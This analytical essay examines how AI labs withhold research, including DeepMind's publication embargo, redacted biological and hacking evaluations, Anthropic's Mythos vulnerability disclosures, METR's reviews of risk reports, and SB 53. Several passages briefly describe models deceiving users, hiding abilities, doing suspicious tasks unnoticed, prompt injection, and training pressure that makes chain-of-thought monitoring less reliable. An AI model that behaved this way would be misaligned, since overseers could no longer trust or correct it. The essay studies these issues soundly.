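Hassabis has given a safety argument for restricting openness, but it is mostly about models and powerful technology in general. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on a 2024 interview, records his view that openness is almost always good, except for technology that can be used for both good and harm, such as AGI. He thought openness was fine at the time but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems could act more independently. He suggested that labs might release open-weight models only when they are about a year behind the frontier.

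This is the misuse reason, with a rough timetable that puts the start of the danger between 2026 and 2028. Staff were already describing the embargo in early 2025, so Hassabis may have changed his mind about the timing, or Google may have introduced the embargo for other reasons. His year-long lag also applies to models that anyone can download, which can do more direct harm than most research papers.

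In February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more its development turns into a race. A lab could use this argument to justify keeping methods from its rivals. But the research that staff said Google was holding back also included unfavourable comparisons with GPT-4. Publishing those would probably have done little to speed up OpenAI, because OpenAI could measure its own lead.

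Hassabis made his clearest statement about the cause in January 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes him as saying that commercial pressure meant companies couldn't share some research as openly, which was "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". Like Sutskever's admission about GPT-4, this is believable partly because it is unflattering. Hassabis was talking about the whole industry, so he didn't confirm what staff had said about particular papers, but he didn't exempt his own company.

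In the same interview, Hassabis said that slower progress as a result of secrecy might be a good thing, because society has a lot to sort out before AGI arrives. He gave commercial reasons for the secrecy itself. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation.

Other people in the industry doubt that secrecy slows anything down. Staff at leading labs often told Albergotti that researchers change employers so quickly that the companies might as well publish. Nolan reports, citing the hiring tracker Zeki Data, that Anthropic hired 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, while Meta hired 21% and OpenAI 14%. Even if these people take no documents and keep their confidentiality agreements, they know which approaches worked and which failed.

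Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made the lab a less attractive place to work. If so, people who left because of the embargo may have taken some of the lab's knowledge to its rivals. Higher pay elsewhere, low morale and Google's shift towards products also contributed to the departures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

In August 2026, Hassabis announced that he would become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he handed operational control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. His remarks are therefore better evidence of the lab's publication rules in 2025 than of its current ones.

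### What Google DeepMind published on safety

The day after the Financial Times report, Google DeepMind released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described it as a call to plan for long-term safety while companies hurried to build and deploy AI. The paper assumes that highly capable AI could exist by 2030. It examines how people might misuse such systems, for example to attack critical infrastructure, and how the systems might pursue the wrong goals and deceive their users. Its proposed defences include blocking access to dangerous capabilities and using AI to help people supervise other AI.

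Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, commended Google DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he had no commercial reason to flatter it. But this paper is a poor test of the publication policy, because reviewers protecting Google's commercial interests would have little reason to stop it. It mainly sets out risks and a research plan, which wouldn't help a rival much, and it makes Google look responsible.

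Google's progress report on responsible AI, published in February 2026, lists more of its safety research from the previous year:

| Date in 2025 | Subject |
|---|---|
| March | Tests of AI's offensive hacking abilities at each stage of an attack |
| March | A method for generating rules of behaviour for robots |
| May | Security principles for AI agents |
| September | Risks from large numbers of agents trading with one another |
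| November | A set of tests for factual accuracy |
| December | Risks from AGI that emerges from a network of less capable agents |

Google chose these examples itself, and several describe risks or principles rather than report experiments. The robot method and the hacking tests are closer to what a competitor might use. A developer can use the hacking tests both to look for dangers and to measure progress.

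A white paper from May 2025 is harder to reconcile with the claim that Google suppresses anything unflattering to Gemini. In it, Google DeepMind (2025) described automated *indirect prompt injection* attacks on Gemini and evaluated several defences. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them instead of the user's. By publishing the paper, Google admitted that its flagship product had a serious weakness and gave other developers practical help.

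The staff, though, complained that Google disliked papers in which Gemini did worse than a competitor, not that it banned discussion of Gemini's faults. The white paper deals with a problem that affects every company's agents, and Google could describe its defences in it alongside the attacks. According to SecurityWeek, Google researchers also published a survey in April 2026 of how malicious web content can manipulate AI agents. A review could approve papers like these and still block an unfavourable comparison.

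Google hasn't always been prompt in publishing model cards, its equivalent of system cards. It first released Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an experimental model, in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, Fortune reported that British lawmakers had accused the company of a "breach of trust" over the delay. Google may have launched the model before its documents were ready. Concerns about misuse or accelerating AI capabilities don't convincingly explain such a delay, since anyone who might exploit the model could already use it.

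The company did better with Gemini 3. It published a safety report with the launch, explaining why it considered the model safe to release and how it had tested the model against its *Critical Capability Levels*, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

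### Whether safety papers are exempt

Google DeepMind publishes safety papers steadily, so it has no general ban on them. But readers can't tell whether safety papers are exempt from the embargo, because a paper published in September could have been finished in August or in March. An alignment method that also improves Gemini could count as both safety research and "strategic" generative AI research, and Google DeepMind hasn't said which category would take precedence.

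If the newest model a paper tests was already six months old when the paper came out, reviewers may have held the paper back. Slow experiments and academic peer review cause the same gap, so it would be informative only across many papers, ideally compared with safety papers from labs that have no embargo.

Staff could say more, but many have signed contracts that forbid them to criticize the company. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that dozens of DeepMind employees had joined an internal discussion about these clauses. One anonymous employee thought the purpose was to intimidate people, whether or not a court would enforce the clauses. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires (Radar Digital, *Google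 DeepMind*, 2026). The older agreements remain in dispute, so an employee who signed one and wants to describe a blocked safety paper must decide whether doing so counts as criticism.

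## Tests of dangerous biological and hacking abilities

Google DeepMind's staff described research that the company held back mainly for commercial reasons. Labs have a better case for secrecy when they test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer, because a full account of the test might help an attacker.

### Why a test can be dangerous

Labs test models for dangerous biological abilities in several ways. Experts may question a model at length, as an attacker might, and judge its answers. Engineers can turn the experts' knowledge into a fixed set of questions and use it to automatically test each new model. Researchers can also run an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

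These tests all have to cover things that would matter to a real attacker, so a good list of questions shows which steps specialists consider important, and the scoring guide contains the right answers. Each fact may already be public, but few people could pick out the relevant ones and put them together. The model's failures are also sensitive, because they show an attacker which parts of its advice to distrust. A record of how testers got past the model's safeguards would be even more useful to an attacker.

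A total score is much less dangerous to publish than the questions and answers. Nobody can make a weapon from knowing that a model got 60% on a secret test, though a breakdown by topic might show where the model could help. We would expect a lab worried only about misuse to hide the questions and answers but publish most of the scores.

Labs also have a scientific reason to keep test questions private, because published questions can end up in a model's training data, as parts of BIG-bench ended up in GPT-4's.

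### Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red teaming the company's model (attacking it to find its weaknesses) by trying to get harmful information from it. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring applied to the public version, and they learned to get around the model's refusals. They also defined what information would be dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it and how accurate it would need to be, because a single alarming answer is rarely enough to cause harm.

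The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. Such answers were infrequent in most areas the experts studied, but not all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought the danger was probably small at the time but growing fast, and that models without safeguards could pose serious risks within two to three years. Changing how the model was trained and filtering its output reduced the harmful answers.

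The team had developed quantitative tests, but Anthropic published no scores. It also didn't say which areas were worst, how often the model gave dangerous answers or how many experts took part. It called the details "highly sensitive". Sensitivity is a convincing reason to withhold the worst areas and the methods for getting past refusals, but a weaker reason to withhold every score. Without scores, readers couldn't tell how often "sometimes" meant or compare the model with its successor.

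Anthropic was briefing governments and rival labs on the details, and it was piloting a process for labs to report such risks to one another. Protecting a commercial advantage therefore doesn't explain this secrecy well.

Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's forecast against its later statements. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports a small controlled study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help, although even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. By 2026, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic was treating several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. This roughly fits the forecast, but Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgement, and a company may treat a model as dangerous partly as a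 precaution.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI published far more numbers from its own study six months later. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet and gave the other 25 GPT-4 as well. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

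Every participant attempted five research tasks, which together covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the scoring guides. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

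| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of people's answers, and that none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4 didn't save people time or make their answers more innovative.

That last result depends on a statistical choice. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some large differences by luck, so they often demand stronger evidence for each one. With ten comparisons, for example, the usual 5% threshold becomes 0.5%. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant as the only comparison. It also noted that these corrections protect against false alarms, but in a warning system, missing a danger may be much worse than a false alarm. Readers could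 therefore draw a more worrying conclusion from OpenAI's figures than the one in its summary.

OpenAI withheld the scoring guides and all but one sample of the tasks, which it called information hazards, meaning that spreading the knowledge in them could cause harm. It also set each task on a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants passed criminal background checks and signed confidentiality agreements. The biologists worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones.

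This caution affected the study's results as well as what OpenAI published. The company limited the study to 100 people, partly because every repeat of such a study exposes more people to dangerous information. A study that small could detect only very large effects.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a gain of 0.88 points is alarming, because they can't see the scoring guide, which shows what a participant had to know to earn a point. OpenAI used a score of 8 as its threshold for concern but admitted that nobody knew how much extra help would be dangerous. It wanted other researchers to help answer this, but had to ask them to work without most of the material.

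The researchers also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected. They thought a lack of laboratory access or practical skill was more likely to stop an attacker. This only slightly weakens the case for hiding the tasks, since specialists had already chosen what to ask.

### Anthropic's system cards in 2026

Anthropic has pointed out that every frontier lab's safety framework mentions biological risk. Its own recent system cards contain a lot of information about its models' capabilities. In 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and hacking. A small number of trusted partners have access to Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards.

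Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. When users ask about subjects such as virology or toxicology, another model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The company is giving up customers in a field it considers AI's greatest opportunity, which is good evidence that its concern about misuse is genuine.

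Anthropic already assumes that its models can help people who have basic training, so it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR, an outside group, could tell from the published cards what kinds of test Anthropic had run and when it had introduced them. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test at this level was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic had introduced with another model in May. Anthropic can therefore show outsiders how old its tests are without revealing any questions.

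Anthropic discloses more about hacking. For Mythos 5.1, it named the tests it used, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks that other researchers use to compare models.

### The software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. Anthropic has a disclosure policy like Google DeepMind's. It reports vulnerabilities privately and gives the software's maintainers time to write a fix (a *patch*) before it publishes the details.

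In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Nicholas Carlini, who had left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because of DeepMind's publication rules, led the technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It reports that an earlier Claude model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, in a test setup that lacked some of the browser's defences.

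The team explained how it searched for new flaws. It put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and the team began with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A rival could easily imitate this procedure but would need a model as good as Mythos Preview to get the same results.

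The team described a few flaws in detail, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. It withheld nearly everything else because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Readers could have used the details to attack people running the software.

Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off the market, which again cost it sales. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, under an initiative called Project Glasswing.

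The risk of misuse explains well why Anthropic left out details, but a company worried about speeding up AI development would also have had reason to announce the model more quietly. In 2023, Anthropic said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Three years later, it published figures showing how far its new model had advanced. It wanted to warn defenders before other developers built similar models, which it expected to happen soon. That may well justify the announcement, but the news could also have pushed rivals to hurry.

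### Hashes and what Anthropic has disclosed

Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims were difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes (the digital fingerprints that Navaie recommends) of 15 reports and exploits that they couldn't yet release. A hash doesn't prove that a document contains anything of value, and the team noted that the files could be empty. Outsiders can't judge the files until Anthropic releases them.

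Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws it had reported by the day of the announcement, the last deadline was 20 August. It is unclear from the public record whether Anthropic has released all 15 documents.

In May, Anthropic started a much larger ledger of hashes for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to use it. Once Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can download the original record, compute its hash and compare the result with the earlier entry. By 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

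| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 629 |
| Public entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of flaws | 95 |

Anthropic calls all 5,087 reported flaws "disclosed", meaning that it has told the maintainers about them, but the public can read about far fewer. The 95 catalogue entries only roughly indicate how many are public, because some flaws have two entries and maintainers sometimes publish a fix without one. The totals cover several Claude models, so they don't show how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found. They also leave out flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says these already included more than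 ten thousand serious flaws by May.

The main bottleneck is the people who have to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. But Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) counted ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit without publication as of 9 June. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

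In the same announcement, Anthropic shortened the limit for flaws it reports from January 2027 onwards, giving maintainers 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic reasoned that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so it can't count on the flaw staying secret for 90 days. We would expect this from a company that keeps secrets to prevent misuse, since hiding a flaw protects nobody once attackers know about it.

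### Judging a test without seeing it

The risk of misuse stops being a reason to withhold a software flaw once users have installed the patch, because publishing it then mostly helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. The disclosure deadline is useful even before that, because it pressures slow maintainers.

Biological knowledge has no such date. Vaccines or better controls on laboratory supplies could reduce a danger, but people can't be patched like software, and publishing a biological test wouldn't push anyone to fix the problem within 90 days. Rediscovery is also a weaker reason to publish. OpenAI argued about GPT-2 that withholding a model achieves little once others have released an equivalent, but a second group learning how to make a weapon would be a poor reason to tell everyone else.

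Labs may therefore have to keep biological questions secret indefinitely, which makes it harder to tell whether a test was good. The questions might be too easy, or might miss the step that stops attackers. Testers might also have failed to get the model to do its best. A low score could then mean either that the model is safe or that the test is bad, and outsiders could not tell which from the score alone.

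The hacking results show how much outsiders can learn once they have some details. In April, Anthropic reported that contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity ratings in 89% of the 198 reports they checked. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude considered serious and confirmed 62.4% of them as both real and serious. These are different measures, but readers who relied on the first would probably have expected the second to be higher.

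Later in the summer, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings for the published flaws that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its ledger listed 202. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could check his figures against the ledger. He couldn't have analyzed the results of a secret biology test in this way.

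Some critics think Anthropic could have disclosed more from the start. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a polemical blog post from flyingpenguin, objects that the 244-page system card for Mythos Preview gives no count of new flaws and no false-positive rate. The claim of "thousands" of flaws was in Anthropic's announcements instead. The objection about the false-positive rate is fair, since that number wouldn't help an attacker.

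The labs respond by showing the sensitive material to a few people. In 2023, Anthropic briefed governments and other labs, and called for impartial third parties to run national security tests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes working with government bodies, national laboratories and outside experts. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3. Anthropic also let the institute test Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

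Selected reviewers can do much of what public readers would do, and government specialists may know more about biological weapons than anyone at the lab. But the labs usually choose the reviewers and set the terms of access, and the public often learns only the reviewers' conclusion. Labs could make these reviews more convincing without publishing any test questions. For example, if a lab published a hash of its biology test before running it, a vetted reviewer could later confirm that the lab hadn't changed the questions after seeing the score.

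## Redactions in risk reports and the rules that allow them

Anthropic has dealt with a similar problem in its risk reports by writing two versions. It gives the full version to some of its staff and usually to METR, then publishes a version with passages removed. METR publishes its own review, which covers both the redactions and the report's argument.

When Anthropic first tried this in 2025, it asked METR to judge the redactions on four points:

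- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public
- **Balance:** whether the company weighed its legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the company

Materiality is probably the most useful of these to outsiders, because if the redacted text matters to METR's view of the risk, readers have to take part of that view on trust.

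### METR's report on GPT-5

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 worked differently, because METR wrote the report itself and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in an online comment:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August

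Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

The checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm. In a similar one for Anthropic, METR asked whether the company had trained the model to hide an ability, and whether METR could see the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. OpenAI's answers, which the public couldn't read in full, made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results weren't misleading, according to METR. Sato's statement can still be true, because removing details from the published text didn't change what METR had learned from them. But the redactions made METR's conclusions harder for readers to check.

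Sato didn't give a reason for each redaction. In its report on another OpenAI model that November, METR explained that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. "Sensitive" could refer to misuse, competition or embarrassment. Redacting the reasoning extracts fits OpenAI's general policy of hiding raw reasoning, but it is harder to guess why the company would want to remove context about an interim report.

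### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. The company said at the start of the report that it had removed some text because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse. It had removed other text to protect commercial secrets, where it thought the public would benefit too little to justify revealing them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions in Anthropic's report as relatively small. The redacted passages covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere in the text.

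METR agreed that Anthropic's two reasons covered the redacted information, but it didn't say which reason applied to which passages. Its explanation was mainly commercial. It said the details would plausibly benefit competitors, and that publishing them would do little for safety or transparency, or even do harm. Neither Anthropic's notice nor METR's review mentioned the risk of speeding up AI progress, although training methods are the kind of information that Anthropic said in 2023 it kept private for that reason.

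METR considered one group of redactions material. It included Anthropic's estimate of how much more *effective compute* it had used to train Opus 4 than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would need to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. The estimate helped METR judge how capable Opus 4 was. METR also relied on redacted details when it agreed that the report's conclusions applied to the newer Opus 4.1.

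A competitor could use an estimate like this to judge how fast Anthropic was advancing. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize the missing information. Anthropic then added that it had shared an estimate with METR, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but it kept the number private. METR thought this was appropriate but couldn't verify the estimate directly, so the public had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic.

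METR's questions did lead Anthropic to correct the public version on another point. Anthropic had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make the reasoning less reliable for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published more information in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

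METR also wanted to check Anthropic's private answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

### The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published a similar report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Its introduction gives much the same two reasons for redacting text, but this time a footnote also explains each of the five redactions. Four footnotes cite "intellectual property protection" and one cites "public safety reasons".

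METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts all five redactions. The reviewers thought that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little harm. They also found two of the labels imprecise. One passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security.

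The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Some of its criticisms depended more on Anthropic's private answers to over two dozen questions, and METR didn't assess whether those answers belonged in the public report. Three examples show what readers of Anthropic's report alone would have missed:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for the predecessor's record to be reassuring. METR learned privately how the scale and training had changed. Partly for this reason, it thought the two models might be too different for the earlier record to offer strong assurance.
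- Anthropic had used a model to look for reinforcement learning tasks that might encourage power-seeking. It reported that this scan had failed on "a small minority" of tasks. METR gave the figure as 4%, and added that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of the tasks the scan had missed.
- Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

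Anthropic let METR publish the 4% figure, which would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor. A competitor would, however, want to know about the changes in scale and training. Those changes also mattered to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic that readers can't judge for themselves.

### The February 2026 Risk Report

Later that month, Anthropic introduced a broader kind of risk report that covers all its released models and some internal ones. METR reviewed the section on automated research. Much of the evidence was private, but this time Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on specific redactions, so METR had no stated reasons to agree or disagree with.

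METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one.

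METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of public reports to the contrary suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any major field. METR therefore relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, some of which others could check.

The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a lab withholds. When Anthropic removes a paragraph from a finished report, it marks the gap and gives a reason, but any evidence it left out from the start doesn't appear as a redaction.

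### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR assessed the companies between 16 February and 16 March, in a process that gave them less control over the final text than earlier reviews had:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.
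2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

In a single statement covering all four companies, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, none had redacted additional information important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't tell from this statement which company redacted the most, or why. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so it had a reason to avoid ranking them by openness.

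METR acknowledged weaknesses in the process. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it said this judgement was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the text doesn't note where. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment.

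Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the release of its non-public information, so the public wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left. One reader commented under METR's summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. The companies do benefit from the evaluation, because METR's judgement is more credible than their own, but they could have left if they disliked the findings.

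METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure to both the assessor and the public. Some of its separate agreements with individual companies still restrict publication more than the pilot did. In June 2026, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

### What the rules let labs remove

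Two sets of rules now deal directly with redactions. The first is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the version that took effect on 8 July, the company says it will aim to minimize redactions in its risk reports.

The second is SB 53, a California law enacted in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

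| | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety, personal privacy, and other reasons it doesn't list | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with federal or state law |
| Disclosure of redactions | Anthropic will disclose that each one exists | The developer must describe the character of the redaction |
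| Justification | Anthropic aims to give a brief one, often "very high-level" | The developer must give one, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits |
| Full version | At least 200 employees receive it | The developer must keep the redacted information for five years |

A developer covered by SB 53 must describe and justify what it redacts, but it can be vague if a precise description would reveal the secret. In a law review post, Martinez points out that developers can't be certain which justifications will be enough. A developer may also have agreed to protect another company's trade secrets, which makes it harder to tell how much the developer can or must redact.

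The law's redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law's transparency rules. For a new model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and it can leave a lot out of a summary without redacting anything. Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and California's public records law gives the public no right to see them.

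SB 53 limits how selective a summary can be by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is less clear whether the redaction clause applies to Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. It says the policy may serve some legal requirements, but that separate documents will address requirements that differ from the policy or go further.

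Anthropic's policy also requires a full external review, including a check of the redactions, if a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably accelerated progress dramatically.

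Anthropic counts a report as significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The decision rests with the company's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Employees who have read the full version can object. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review whether or not a report meets the test, according to Anthropic (2026).

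External reviewers receive everything except text that Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They must comment on the same four points that METR considered in 2025. They can't publish confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size, but they are free to criticize the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. Until a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic can publish a heavily redacted report without an external review unless the trust requests one. Anthropic has still asked METR to review several reports on models it considered below the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency from risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

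A third set of rules comes from the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

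The code relies more on disclosure to regulators than to the public. Developers report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove material from these summaries to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't appear to require them to mark or justify each removal for the public, so it is weaker than SB 53 on this point.

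### Whether the reasons have become more specific

In 2023, OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding a list of facts about GPT-4 without saying which reason applied to which fact. The footnotes in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report are better because they show where each passage is missing and which reason the company gives for it. Anthropic described four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property, so by its own account most were commercial.

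The new rules may not have prompted these footnotes. Anthropic published them two weeks before it introduced the version of its policy that requires risk reports, so it may have written the policy to match what it was already doing. SB 53 was already law and may have influenced both the footnotes and the policy. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published a risk report that gives a separate reason for each redaction. The list of what was missing from the GPT-5 report came from a METR employee answering a question online.

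The labels are also broad. Readers can't tell from the label "intellectual property protection" whether a passage contains a training method or a measurement, or how a competitor could use it. METR could correct two of Anthropic's five labels because it had read the passages, but other readers had no way to notice the errors.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor SB 53 lists acceleration as a reason for redaction. A lab that removes a training detail because it fears speeding up its rivals would probably label the detail as intellectual property or a trade secret, just as a lab protecting its profits would. Anthropic's list is open-ended, so the company could still cite acceleration when redacting a risk report. But SB 53's list is closed, so fear of acceleration wouldn't justify redacting a document the law requires unless the developer could argue that publishing the text would endanger public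 safety or national security.

Navaie recommends that developers reconsider a redaction after a certain time, but Anthropic's policy and SB 53 don't require this either. A developer can therefore keep a passage secret after the original reason no longer applies, without giving a new one. SB 53 does require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator with the power to demand it could later compare it with the reason the developer gave.

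## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the evidence removed from it

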